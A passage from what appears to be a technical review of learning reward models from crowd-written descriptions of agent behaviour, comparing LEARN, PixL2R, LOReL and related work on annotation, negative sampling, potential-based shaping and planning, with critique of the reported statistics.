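With three workers per clip, LEARN's 2,708 clips would yield 8,124 sentences. Goyal and colleagues discarded the sets that looked careless, which left 6,870, or about 2.5 per clip. PixL2R's 520 sentences can cover at most 40% of its 1,300 videos, but this was enough because the team reused the sentences across scenarios.

A second description of the same clip gives the model another wording for the same images and may also reveal a mistake. PixL2R's samples include "Close the door" and "Open the door" for a single task, and at least one looks wrong. A conflict between two descriptions doesn't show which to trust. A third can help, but free-form sentences are hard to compare by majority vote because three workers may write three different correct descriptions.

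Extra descriptions of the same clip use budget that could pay for extra clips. If Nair and colleagues had had more robot data, they could have used 6,000 sentences to describe 6,000 episodes once each. They had an existing set of 3,000, so describing each episode a second time was a cheap way to get more out of the data.

### Written specifications for describing video

The instructions for all three tasks fit on a page. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*. For this project, called CHAI, they worked for a year with more than 100 professional video creators, including filmmakers and game designers, to specify what a video description should contain. They wanted to improve models that caption and generate video, not to train agents, but many of the same questions arise.

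CHAI's annotators describe five aspects of each video: the subjects, the scene, the motion, the spatial layout and the camera. The project defines about 200 terms for these aspects, called primitives, and provides example videos and rules for difficult cases. "Bird's-eye view", for instance, applies only when the camera points straight down. Much of this vocabulary is irrelevant to a robot at a desk, because the camera there is fixed.

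The guidelines on motion are closer to what a reward model needs. Annotators ask in turn whether a subject is doing something, whether it is interacting with an object or another subject, and whether a group is acting together. They describe events in order and name the specific action, writing "A chef flips an omelet in a pan" rather than "A person is using a pan". They add a colour or position to distinguish similar objects. They leave out opinions and mark guesses with phrases such as "it could be that".

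For first-person game recordings, the motion guidelines advise annotators to write that the camera moves randomly when it turns this way and that, rather than list every turn. The same approach would suit clips of an untrained agent, because a list of every movement would be long and would match no command that a user is likely to give. The guidelines also ask for the effect of an interaction where it is relevant, such as a car bending a traffic sign. But they have no equivalent of LOReL's rule for attempts that fall short, so a project that trains reward models would have to add one.

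Cen and colleagues also collected captions from crowd workers told only to describe the subject, background, motion and camera in detail. These captions averaged about 110 words and scored 3.2 out of 5 in a human evaluation. One worker described an ordinary building as a "circular tower" because a wide-angle lens had bent its outline. CHAI's finished captions averaged about 405 words and scored 5.0. This difference isn't due to the specification alone, because CHAI's annotators also had long training, corrected model-written drafts instead of starting from scratch, and had reviewers check their work. The raters included the project's own best annotators.

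Simpler written rules, such as a minimum length, can exclude complete descriptions of simple behaviour. According to Cen and colleagues, the annotation page for ActivityNet Captions, a 2017 video dataset, accepted only answers of at least three sentences with at least five words each. That rule would have rejected "wait" and "go left", two LEARN descriptions that may well have been complete.

### Pay and time

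Goyal and colleagues give no figures for pay or working time in the LEARN paper. For CHAI, Cen and colleagues pay annotators a base rate of \$30 for ten videos with five captions each, or 60 cents per caption. They deduct up to \$15 for low accuracy and add \$5 for high accuracy throughout. Annotators average 15 minutes per video, so the base rate works out at \$12 an hour. Reviewers receive between \$15 and \$35 for checking the same ten videos, with more when the annotator made more mistakes, so review adds at least 50% to the base cost.

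Captions about motion average 54 words and take about two minutes each. Captions about spatial layout average 117 words and take five minutes, and their drafts need the most correction. The crowd workers who wrote from scratch also needed 15 minutes per video, but produced only about a quarter as many words, or roughly seven a minute. LEARN's 20 printed descriptions average about seven words each, so at this pace all 8,124 LEARN sentences would have taken about 130 hours to write. This estimate is very rough, because writing a detailed caption takes more thought than writing "go down the ladder".

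CHAI's largest cost is training the annotators. They usually need one and a half to three months of paid practice to reach 90% accuracy on the project's tests. Only about 20 of more than 600 applicants went on to write captions. Cen and colleagues give this as the main reason they limited their first release to about 4,000 videos.

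## Training a model to judge whether a description fits a clip

The crowd workers produce a list of clips, each with one or more sentences. Most researchers use this list to train the relatedness model as a classifier. It takes a clip and a sentence and estimates the probability that the sentence fits the clip.

The workers' list of clips and descriptions isn't enough to train the model, because it contains only positive pairs, in which the description fits the clip. A model that output 1 for every pair would agree with the whole list but be useless as a reward. Researchers therefore add negative pairs, usually by pairing clips with sentences written for other clips, but nobody has checked that these sentences don't also fit.

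Write $f(\tau, l)$ for the model's output for clip $\tau$ and sentence $l$. Training adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim P}\big[\ln f(\tau,l)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{(\tau',l')\sim N}\big[\ln\big(1-f(\tau',l')\big)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of positive pairs and $N$ the set of negative pairs. An output of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the pair is positive and about 2.30 if it is negative, so confident mistakes are expensive. If the same kind of pair sometimes appears as a positive and sometimes as a negative, the loss is lowest when the output equals the share of appearances that are positive.

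### Counting joystick moves

LEARN applies this loss to a very simple representation of behaviour, based on the player's actions and not the screen images. To make a training example, Goyal and colleagues pick two random moments in a clip, count how often each of the 18 joystick moves occurs between them, and divide each count by the number of time steps. They call the resulting 18 fractions, which add up to 1, an action-frequency vector.

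Suppose a segment lasts 60 time steps. The player jumps for 6 steps, moves left for 30 and does nothing for the last 24. The vector has 0.1 for "jump", 0.5 for "left", 0.4 for "no action" and 0 for the other 15 moves. If the player moves left for 30 steps first and then jumps for 6, the vector is the same, so LEARN cannot learn to distinguish "jump, then go left" from "go left, then jump", however much training data it has. A diagonal jump produces a different vector, because jump-left is a separate move with its own entry.

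Goyal and colleagues use each vector in three ways:

- They pair it with a sentence that a worker wrote for the clip, which makes a positive pair.
- They pair it with a sentence chosen at random from the rest of the data, which makes a negative pair.
- They replace it with a random vector and keep the original sentence, which also makes a negative pair.

They made 160,000 training pairs and 40,000 validation pairs this way, about 29 for each of the 6,870 sentences. They could make this many because a single clip contains many segments.

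The network is small. One set of layers processes the action vector, and an encoder turns the sentence into a list of numbers. Further layers take both results and output probabilities for "related" and "unrelated", which add up to 1.

The random vectors are probably easy to reject. Ten of the 18 moves together make up less than 1% of the actions in the training data. If a random vector spreads its weight evenly on average, those ten moves get more than half of it, and the network can reject the vector without using the sentence. Such pairs teach the network little about what words mean. They may still be useful, because an untrained agent also acts almost at random, and its behaviour should get a low score whatever the command.

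Cutting random segments also creates some false positives. A segment between two random moments includes a button press in the middle of the clip half the time, and one near either end less often. Averaged over all positions, the segment includes the press a third of the time. This hardly matters for "go left", since most segments of such a clip show movement to the left. But for "go left jumping once", most of the positive examples may contain no jump.

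This could be one reason why LEARN had trouble with the word "jump". Goyal and colleagues measured how the model's score correlated with the frequency of each move while an agent was learning. For "climb down the ladder", the score had a slight positive correlation with "down" (0.07) and strong negative correlations with the other common moves, which is roughly the desired pattern. For "jump once and climb down the stick", the correlation was 0.40 with "down", 0.11 with "jump" and 0.25 with jump-right, which the sentence does not mention. Goyal and colleagues suggest that players mostly jump in combination with a direction and that people use the same word for all three kinds of jump.

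A model given only actions also has no information about whether there was a skull to jump over. Goyal and colleagues think LEARN works anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. But actions alone aren't enough when the objects move. In the workshop version of *PixL2R*, Goyal and colleagues point out that people describe tabletop tasks by naming an object, whose position changes from scene to scene. "Push the green button" may require moving the arm left in one scene and right in the next, so the model needs images of the table.

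### Scoring an unfinished attempt

PixL2R takes video from three cameras, because from a single viewpoint the arm may hide an object or two different situations may look the same. For each camera, a convolutional network (a standard type for images) turns every frame into a list of numbers. The model joins the three lists for each moment and passes the resulting sequence to an LSTM, a network that reads its input step by step and keeps a running summary. A second LSTM does the same for the words of the sentence, and a few more layers turn the two summaries into a score. During training, Goyal and colleagues keep each frame with probability 0.1, so a typical video of 131 frames shrinks to about 13. This speeds up training and makes the model less sensitive to small differences between trajectories.

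Each of PixL2R's partial training videos contains the first $l$ frames of an $L$-frame video, where $l$ is a random number from 1 to $L$. These partial videos made plain classification harder to learn, because the loss penalizes a wrong guess after a few frames as much as a wrong answer about the complete video.

Goyal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no label with a target that grows with the length of the partial video:

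$$y = s \cdot \frac{l}{L}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the sentence fits the full video and −1 if it does not. When the model has been given 40 of a video's 131 frames, the target is $40/131 \approx 0.31$ if the sentence fits and −0.31 if it does not. The model outputs a score between −1 and 1, and training minimises the squared difference between score and target.

If the model gets the size of the target right but the sign wrong, the squared error is $(2l/L)^2$, which is 0.37 after 40 frames and 4 after all 131. Early mistakes therefore add little to the loss, and the model can output values close to 0 until the video shows what the arm is doing. The regression target probably also has an advantage as a reward, because it keeps rising until the task is complete. A good classifier should output a number near 1 as soon as the arm is clearly heading for the button, which leaves the score little room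 to rise when the arm presses it.

The results favour regression, though not decisively. When Goyal and colleagues added the model's score to Meta-World's hand-written dense reward, agents completed the task 126.9 times on average with regression and 102.0 times with classification, compared with 79.4 times with the dense reward alone. Only the regression version was significantly better than the dense reward alone, but Goyal and colleagues did not test the two versions against each other.

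Goyal and colleagues also tested simpler networks. A model given only the latest frame did about as well as the full model (133.5 completions), while one that averaged the frames brought no benefit (78.4). They attribute the second result to the loss of frame order, without which the model can't tell which way the arm is moving. But a single frame doesn't show this either, so a more likely reason is that averaging blurs the arm's current position. Ignoring word order did no harm (138.3). In this data, the words "open" and "window" are enough to identify the task.

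The target has a weakness too, because it treats the share of time elapsed as the share of the task completed. This is reasonable for recordings of a trained policy that goes fairly directly to its goal. But an agent that is still learning may hover above the table for a hundred frames, and PixL2R has no training videos to teach it to give this behaviour a low score.

### Comparing a first and a later image

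LOReL avoids partial videos by ignoring most of the video. Its reward $R_\theta(s_0, s, l)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, judges only whether the change from the first image $s_0$ to a later image $s$ completes the command $l$. Nair and colleagues train it with the cross-entropy loss, which for this model is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_0,s_T,l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ln R_\theta(s_0,s_T,l)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s'_0,s'_T,l')\sim \mathcal{N}}\big[\ln\big(1-R_\theta(s'_0,s'_T,l')\big)\big]$$

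where $s_T$ is the last image of an episode, $\mathcal{D}$ the annotated data and $\mathcal{N}$ the negatives that the researchers make from it.

The first image is necessary because a picture of an open drawer doesn't show whether the robot opened it. Relative commands also depend on the first image. "Move right" means to the right of where the arm started, so a planner can repeat the command from the new position to keep the arm moving.

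Many different pictures can show a completed "open the drawer", and one picture can satisfy many sentences. A classifier can accept all of these matches, which is an advantage over predicting a picture of the finished task from the sentence, an alternative Nair and colleagues considered. However, LOReL can't reward anything that doesn't show in the two images, such as how slowly a drawer was closed. The end-state rewards of Williams and colleagues had the same limit.

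The network stacks the two images and passes them through eight convolutional layers. It then joins the result with 768 numbers that represent the sentence and outputs the score. On the real robot, it uses images from four cameras.

With only 1,600 usable episodes, such a network can easily memorise its positive examples. On the real robot, Nair and colleagues therefore assume that the command fits any pairing of an image from the first quarter of an episode with one from the last quarter, and they count every such pair as positive. An episode of 50 steps then gives about 150 pairs instead of one. Some of these pairs are wrong. If a drawer only starts to open at step 45, the images from steps 0 and 40 are labelled as an example of opening it, although the drawer has not moved yet. The extra pairs still helped overall, and without them the real robot's average success rate fell from 66% to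 32%. In simulation, where they had 50,000 episodes, Nair and colleagues used only the first and last images.

They also shifted the training images slightly and varied their colours, which makes memorising harder as well.

### Negatives with the same objects in view

A randomly chosen sentence often mentions an object that is not in the clip. If the video shows a button and the sentence mentions a faucet, the model can reject the pair because there is no faucet in the video. It can get most of its training pairs right this way without using any information about what the arm does. The shortcut fails in use because a user who asks the robot to turn the faucet has a faucet on the table, so the score would be high before the robot had done anything.

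PixL2R chooses its negatives to prevent this. When a scene contains several objects, Goyal and colleagues take the wrong sentence from a task that involves another object in that scene. The faucet is then visible whether the arm turns it or presses the button beside it. They choose from all 12 other tasks only when the scene has a single object.

This procedure rarely pairs a video with a sentence about the opposite action on the same object. In a scene with several objects, the wrong sentence always concerns a different object, so a video of a window opening never appears with "close the window". That pair can come up only in single-object scenes, in about one of twelve draws if tasks are chosen evenly. The model still seems to have learned something about the difference, since the verb influenced its predictions for windows and faucets. A project that depends on distinguishing opposite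 actions would do better to include such pairs deliberately.

In LOReL, Nair and colleagues create some negative examples by swapping the first and last images of an episode and keeping the sentence. An episode in which the drawer opens becomes one in which it closes, so it serves as a negative example of "open the drawer". The two versions show the same objects and differ only in the direction of the change. Training uses balanced batches of positives, negatives from other episodes and swapped negatives.

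The table shows how often the real robot completed each command in ten trials, with the full method and after Nair and colleagues removed one component.

| Command | Full method | Without swapped images | Without extra positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Open the right drawer | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Move the stapler | 50% | 0% | 70% |
| Reach the marker | 70% | 70% | 10% |
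| Reach the cabinet | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Average | 66% | 36% | 32% |

Without the swapped images, the robot got worse at all three tasks that require moving an object but no worse at the two that only require reaching one. This fits the explanation that the model had been scoring whether a drawer or stapler was present instead of whether it had changed. In simulation, removing the swapped images made almost no difference (56% to 55%). Nair and colleagues point out that the simulated data set is much larger and that the simulated scene always contains the same objects. When every episode has the same drawer, faucet and mugs, the model can't use their presence to tell which sentence belongs to an episode.

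The stapler result is odd, because swapping should produce wrong labels for this command. If the stapler moved from left to right, the swapped images show it moving from right to left, which still fits "move the stapler". Stopping the model from relying on the mere presence of a stapler apparently mattered more than avoiding these wrong labels, though ten trials are not enough to be sure.

Negative examples made by swapping images can't replace those that use sentences from other episodes. When Nair and colleagues removed the latter in simulation, success fell from 56% to 27%. With swapped images alone, the model can learn that closing a drawer is not opening it, but no training example shows that turning a faucet is not opening a drawer.

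The model trained without those negatives also fit its training data much more easily, although it gave a worse reward. High accuracy may therefore only mean that the negatives were easy, and researchers can compare two models by accuracy only if both were tested on the same kind of negatives. This is a concern for LEARN, whose validation pairs presumably include random action vectors as well as mismatched sentences.

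Cao and colleagues replaced LEARN's action counts with 15 frames from each clip and took their negative sentences from a different part of the same game recording. Two moments from the same recording are more likely to share a room than two from different games, so these negatives should be somewhat harder than LEARN's. They produced about 12,000 pairs, half of them positive. They kept their pre-trained image and sentence encoders fixed and trained only the layers that relate images to words.

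### Negative pairs that are actually true

All these methods assume that a sentence taken from elsewhere does not fit the clip. Sometimes it does, which makes the pair a false negative. LOReL lists its 25 most frequent sentences, so we can estimate how often this happens for one command.

The 1,600 episodes that Nair and colleagues kept have two sentences each, or 3,200 in total. Of these, 140 are "open the left drawer". A negative for this command can come from any of the other 3,060, because LOReL treats every different wording as a different instruction. But 101 of those are "open left drawer", 55 are "open the drawer" and 31 are "open drawer". If all 187 describe the same act, the share of false negatives is

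$$\frac{101 + 55 + 31}{3200 - 140} = \frac{187}{3060} \approx 6\%$$

If training used only one sentence per episode and the counts covered only those sentences, the share would be $187/1460$, or about 13%. Both figures are rough. Some workers who wrote "open the drawer" may have meant the right one, which would lower the share. But the 25 sentences make up only about a third of the annotations, and the rest include other ways of saying the same thing, such as "open the top left drawer", which would raise it.

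A false-negative rate of 6% does little harm here. With equal numbers of positives and negatives from other episodes, a model that fits the data perfectly would score a real opening of the left drawer at $1/(1+0.06) \approx 0.94$ instead of 1. The planner would still rank this outcome above the alternatives, which is all it has to do. Nair and colleagues also report learning an effective reward despite such errors.

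LOReL's simulated data have this problem more systematically. If several objects move in an episode, the labelling program joins the phrases describing each movement in random order, for instance "turn the faucet right and move the black mug left". Because this label differs from "turn the faucet right", the episode can serve as a negative example for the shorter command even though the robot fulfilled it. The same two phrases in the opposite order also count as a different instruction.

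LEARN's random sentences probably include more false negatives for clips of common acts than for clips of rare ones. Of the 20 randomly selected descriptions that Goyal and colleagues print, three describe little more than climbing down a ladder. If this small sample is typical, a random sentence would fit a clip of an agent climbing down a ladder about one time in seven.

PixL2R avoids the problem with synonyms because it chooses negatives by task. "Open the window" and "Open the yellow window" belong to the same task, so neither is used as a negative for the other's videos. But a vague description can still fit the wrong task. One worker wrote "Push the green button" for one task, and another wrote "push in the green button" for the coffee machine. If both objects are on the table, the model may learn to reject "Push the green button" for a video in which the arm pushes a green button.

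The overlap between LEARN's clips is another source of error in Cao and colleagues' approach. Each recording has about 135 clips, and unless the researchers exclude neighbouring clips, roughly 3% of the negative sentences come from a clip that shares frames with the one being labelled and may describe the same jump.

### Wordings that do not occur in the training data

Users will phrase commands in ways that no annotator did. A relatedness model's accuracy on these new phrasings depends mostly on its sentence encoder, the part that turns words into numbers. PixL2R's encoder learns only from its training sentences, which contain 248 different words, so it has not learned the meaning of any other word.

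Goyal and colleagues tried three encoders for LEARN. InferSent, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text, represents a whole sentence as 4,096 numbers. GloVe supplies pre-trained numbers for single words, and a further network learns to combine them. The third encoder was trained only on the game descriptions. A pre-trained encoder already represents similar sentences in similar ways, but it is less able to adapt to the language of the game. They selected the encoder for each test task based on its results on the other 14 tasks.

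Nair and colleagues also tested smaller changes in wording than the volunteers' creative rephrasings when they compared LOReL with and without its pre-trained encoder in simulation.

| Wording of the command | Pre-trained encoder | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("close drawer") | 56% | 40% |
| New verb ("shut drawer") | 51% | 33% |
| New noun ("close container") | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun ("shut container") | 47% | 17% |
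| Volunteers' own wording | 46% | 21% |

The version trained from scratch still did well when only the noun was new, presumably because the familiar words were enough to identify one of only six tasks. For example, if only the faucet turns, "turn tap left" must refer to the faucet. When both the verb and the noun were new, its success rate fell by more than half, while that of the version with the pre-trained encoder fell by only nine percentage points. The pre-trained version also did better on the original commands, so its advantage is not limited to synonyms.

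Nair and colleagues also added small random changes to the 768 numbers representing each sentence during training, so that the network could not depend on the exact numbers for one wording. On the real robot, the command "Open the left drawer" worked in 9 of 10 trials, and the much longer "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully" worked in 7 of 10. The stapler command worked in 5 of 10 trials in both its short version and a similarly long one.

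These experiments all use new wordings of tasks the model was trained on. An encoder may place "shut" near "close", but the model can't learn from this what a new kind of movement looks like in images. It needs recordings of the movement, or at least of its parts, paired with descriptions.

### Negatives from the agent's own attempts

LEARN, PixL2R and LOReL make all of their negatives before the agent starts learning. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) instead adds new negatives as the policy learns, using the states the agent reaches. The agent moves coloured blocks around a small grid, and the positives pair instructions with examples of finished arrangements. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the model's output for the current state is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

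This method's negatives have the advantage of showing the agent's current mistakes. A PixL2R negative shows the arm successfully doing something else, whereas a negative here may show a red circle one square away from where it should be. If the policy finds a wrong arrangement that the model accepts, that arrangement soon appears among the negatives, so the model can learn to reject it, unlike a model whose training data is fixed.

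But the method runs into trouble when the agent succeeds, because the correct arrangements that it produces also count as negatives. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's states satisfy the instruction, and that they are spread over the possible arrangements in the same way as the positive examples. With equal weight on positives and negatives, the best output for a correct arrangement is

$$\frac{1}{1+p}$$

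At $p = 0.1$ this is 0.91, but at $p = 0.9$ it is 0.53, barely above the 0.5 cut-off for a reward. If the agent always builds the same correct arrangement, that arrangement may appear more often among the negatives than among the positives. Its score can then drop below 0.5, and the agent loses its reward.

*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case for a related method that learns from demonstrations. If the agent is perfect, its behaviour differs from the expert's only in incidental details, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning those details. Successful attempts may then get rewards as low as failed ones.

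To limit this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the policy's states by the model's own score and discard the highest, since these are the most likely to be correct. They got their best results by discarding 75% and using the rest as negatives. When they kept more, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps. Discarding too many removes the high-scoring near misses from which the model could learn most. With 75% discarded, the model's accuracy reached 99.5% on the task with spatial relations.

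In a further test on this task, the agent followed a held-out tenth of the 990 possible instructions as well as the ones it had trained on. This generalisation differs from LOReL's because the instructions are formal expressions generated by a grammar, such as one meaning "put a red circle above a blue square". The held-out instructions were new combinations of known symbols, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would handle synonyms or vague sentences.

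The method also needed many examples. The agent succeeded 60% of the time with 8,000 positive pairs, and the best results required more than 100,000. A program can generate that many pairs for a grid of blocks, but LOReL's crowd workers wrote only 6,000 sentences, and PixL2R's crowd workers wrote 520.

The two approaches could be combined by training a model on crowd descriptions first and then adding states from the agent's attempts. Goyal and colleagues suggest something similar as future work for PixL2R, where the model would continue training on trajectories generated while the agent is learning. Those trajectories would have no descriptions, so somebody would have to label them, or the researchers would have to assume that they are failures. That assumption becomes less accurate as the agent improves.

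## Using the model's score to train an agent

A trained relatedness model can score new behaviour against any command. LEARN and PixL2R add this score to an existing reward, such as 1 point for reaching the goal, so the score only has to help the agent find the goal sooner. LOReL has no other reward, and its robot picks the actions that score highest, so a mistake in the score changes the robot's objective.

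### Adding the score to an existing reward

The simplest approach would be to pay the agent its score at every step. But an agent that found a high-scoring position could then keep collecting the score by staying there, and might never go on to the goal. Goyal and colleagues instead pay the agent for changes in the score. They turn LEARN's two output probabilities into a potential

$$\phi = p(\text{related}) - p(\text{unrelated})$$

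which lies between −1 and 1, and the added reward at step $t$ is

$$F_t = \gamma\,\phi_t - \phi_{t-1}$$

This method is called potential-based shaping. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the command is "climb down the ladder", and the model's score starts out neutral. The agent moves down twice and then jumps.

| Step | p(related) | φ | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.0 | |
| 1 (down) | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.0 = 0.198 |
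| 2 (down) | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.394 |
| 3 (jump) | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.204 |

In the jump, the agent loses about half the reward it gained in the previous step. If it then went back and forth between potentials of 0.4 and 0.6, it would gain 0.194 on the way up and lose 0.204 on the way down, so it could not increase its total reward by repeating this.

LEARN computes the potential from the share of each joystick move since the start of the episode, so a single action has less effect as the episode goes on. A first jump after 10 steps raises the share of jumps from 0 to about 0.09, but a first jump after 200 steps raises it to only about 0.005. Most of the guidance therefore probably comes early in an episode.

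### Why the best policy stays the same

Over $T$ steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\phi_t-\phi_{t-1}\big)=\gamma^{T}\phi_T-\phi_0$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example, both sides come to 0.388. The starting potential $\phi_0$ is the same for every policy, since the agent hasn't acted yet. The term $\gamma^T\phi_T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, because $\phi$ never exceeds 1. In the long run, shaping therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still the best.

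Episodes that end early leave a remainder, which varies between policies. If the agent finishes at step 50 with a potential of 0.4, the remainder is $0.99^{50} \times 0.4 \approx 0.24$. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes it. Goyal and colleagues' published formulas for LEARN and PixL2R omit this step, although their code may include it.

The general proof by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) requires the potential to depend only on the state. LEARN's potential doesn't meet this condition if the state is just the situation in the game. With the figure on the same ladder, the potential will be different after ten jumps than after none.

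Goyal and colleagues solve this by adding a list $g$ to the state, which counts how often the agent has made each of the 18 moves. Each action raises one count by 1, and the counts have no effect on the game or its reward. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest total reward that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ of the original game. For the enlarged game, Goyal and colleagues define

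$$\hat{Q}((s,g),a) = Q^*(s,a)$$

They show that $\hat{Q}$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, under which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An optimal policy for the original game, which ignores the counts, is therefore also optimal in the enlarged game. The potential depends only on the state in the enlarged game, so the 1999 proof applies. The enlarged game may also have optimal policies that use the counts, but they earn no more reward.

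Goyal and colleagues do something similar for PixL2R, where they treat everything the agent has encountered in the episode so far as the state.

This guarantee covers the best policy, which the agent may not find in the time available. A misleading potential can still slow learning by drawing the agent to the wrong places.

### How much shaping helped in Montezuma's Revenge

For each of the 15 test tasks, Goyal and colleagues made a reference trajectory and had crowd workers write three descriptions of it, which then served as commands. They trained the agent for 500,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They did ten runs for each description, plus ten for each task with only the reward for reaching the goal.

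The agents successfully completed 1,529 episodes on average with language and 903 without. Goyal and colleagues call this a 60% improvement, but the two counts give 69%. With language, the agents reached 903 successes after 358,464 steps, 28% sooner than without it.

These averages depend heavily on one easy task. According to Cao and colleagues, agents completed task 4, which is little more than climbing down a ladder, about 12,000 times with LEARN and 6,000 times without it. Spread over 15 tasks, that difference adds 400 to the average, nearly two-thirds of the total gain of 626. In task 6, where the agent has to pass under skulls before reaching a ladder, even the agents with LEARN succeeded only about 90 times.

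The number of tasks in which language helped is better evidence. Agents with language learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and significantly slower in 1, with no significant difference in the other 3. After training, Goyal and colleagues ran each policy for another 10,000 steps. The policies trained with language were significantly better in 8 tasks, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. Since shaping doesn't change which policy is best, the agents without language had presumably not finished learning in those 8 tasks.

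The wording of the command also affected learning. In task 6, two of the three descriptions mention both going left and going down the ladder, and both led to faster learning. The third, "move to the left and go under the skulls", leaves out the ladder. With it, the score tended to fall as the agent moved down more often, even though the route requires moving down, and learning was not significantly faster. In task 14, the task that got worse, two of the three descriptions contain the word "jump", which LEARN had trouble with.

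In task 8, Goyal and colleagues added random noise to the potential, and language still helped when the noise was substantial. This is weak evidence that LEARN tolerates errors in its relatedness model, because random noise changes at every step and tends to average out, whereas the model's errors recur every time the agent repeats the same behaviour.

### Shaping with images

PixL2R had 39 test scenarios, three for each of its 13 tasks. Goyal and colleagues first trained agents without language in each scenario, using either the sparse reward or Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. They kept the 16 scenarios in which the dense reward led to significantly more successes than the sparse one. They assumed that the other 23 were either easy enough to learn from the sparse reward or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps even with the dense reward.

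In these 16 scenarios, adding language to the sparse reward helped significantly (p = 0.007). This comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of language, because scenarios were more likely to be selected if their sparse-reward runs happened to go badly, and the same runs seem to have served as the baseline. Selection also favoured scenarios whose dense-reward baseline runs happened to go well, so the comparison with the dense reward may understate the benefit.

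The next table gives the average number of successful episodes when Goyal and colleagues added different versions of the model's score to the dense reward. Each p-value is for a comparison with the dense reward alone.

| Reward | Successful episodes | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| Latest frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| Word order ignored | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
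| One camera instead of three | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| Classification instead of regression | 102.0 | 0.64 |
| Frames averaged | 78.4 | 0.96 |

PixL2R increased successes by 60% even though the agent already had a reward written by experts. Goyal and colleagues think the hand-written rewards were poorly tuned, which is plausible because each contains several hand-set parameters. The evidence for the full model is moderate, since a p-value of 0.034 is unremarkable among six comparisons. But two simpler versions also did well, which makes a chance result less likely.

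Cao and colleagues reused LEARN's 15 tasks to test a model that uses frames from the game. Their agents completed about 1,760 episodes on average, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN and 800 to 850 without language. They report a 90% improvement over no language, but their figures imply at least 107%. The 90% would roughly match LEARN's improvement over a baseline of 800. They report no significance test for the difference from LEARN, and more than half of that difference again seems to come from task 4.

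Cao and colleagues' model was 67% accurate at matching clips with sentences, against about 82% for LEARN's, yet it gave a slightly better reward. The two accuracies aren't comparable, because the mismatched pairs in Cao and colleagues' data were probably harder to reject.

### Planning with the score alone

LOReL's robot has no goal reward that could correct the score. It plans its actions with a video-prediction model, which takes the current image and a series of actions and predicts the images that would follow. Such a model needs no sentences, so it can also learn from episodes that nobody has described. In simulation, the method of Nair and colleagues works as follows:

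1. The planner samples 200 random sequences of 20 actions.
2. The video model predicts the final image for each sequence.
3. The reward model scores each final image against the first image and the command.
4. The planner keeps the best 10% and samples new sequences that resemble them.
5. After three rounds, the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

On the real robot, the planner considers 48 sequences of only five actions in each round. The robot carries out the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again, for up to 30 steps. Shorter plans presumably help because prediction errors build up over time and the robot can correct them when it takes the next image.

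A user can give this robot a new command without further training, because the planner only needs a new score. LEARN and PixL2R have to train a new policy for each task, which took 500,000 steps in their experiments. A physical robot would take a long time to collect that many steps.

The real robot's average success rate of 66% was measured by fairly lenient criteria. A drawer had to open by one inch at any point in the episode, and it started slightly open to make it easier to grasp. Any movement of the stapler counted as success, as did touching the cabinet for "reach the cabinet". A robot that moved at random might sometimes meet these criteria, and the real-robot experiments had no random baseline. But chance can't explain much of the result for the stapler and the drawers, because without the swapped-image negatives, the robot never moved the stapler or opened the right drawer in ten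 trials each.

### How much ten trials can show

The robot opened the left drawer in 9 of 10 trials and the right drawer in 4 of 10. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates (by Wilson's method) are about 60% to 98% for the left drawer and 17% to 69% for the right. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06 for the difference. The left drawer is probably easier for this robot, but we can't be confident of that from 20 trials.

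The average is more reliable because it is based on 50 trials, and its interval runs from about 52% to 78%. The drop to 36% without swapped images is unlikely to be due to chance. These intervals cover only chance variation between trials. They don't account for how well the robot would follow other commands, or how much the result would vary if Nair and colleagues trained the reward model again.

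The simulated experiments are much larger. Nair and colleagues trained three models and tested each one 100 times on each of six tasks, for a total of 1,800 trials.

### Comparison with imitating the same data

An alternative is to skip the reward and train a policy to copy the recorded actions, with the image and the sentence as input. In simulation, LOReL beat this imitation method by more than 25%. Nair and colleagues seem to mean percentage points, since they also describe a fall from 56% to 51% as a drop of 5%. If so, imitation succeeded in less than 31% of trials, compared with 56% for LOReL.

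A random policy produced all the data. An imitator copies its movements, including those that contributed nothing to the result. The imitator learned roughly which direction each command called for, but failed at tasks that need finer control, such as turning the faucet left. LOReL uses the same episodes to learn what a turned faucet looks like and what each action does, and can then put together a better sequence than any in the data.

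The advantage may well disappear with better data. If skilled people had operated the robot, most recorded actions would be worth copying, and imitation would avoid errors from both the reward model and the video model. Lynch and Sermanet's robot learned a range of tasks by imitating human play.

Nair and colleagues also compared LOReL with offline reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the last image of each matching episode and 0 for earlier ones. The offline method barely learned. Planning towards a picture of the finished task, using a standard measure of image similarity, performed about 30% worse than LOReL.

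### Why optimisation finds false positives

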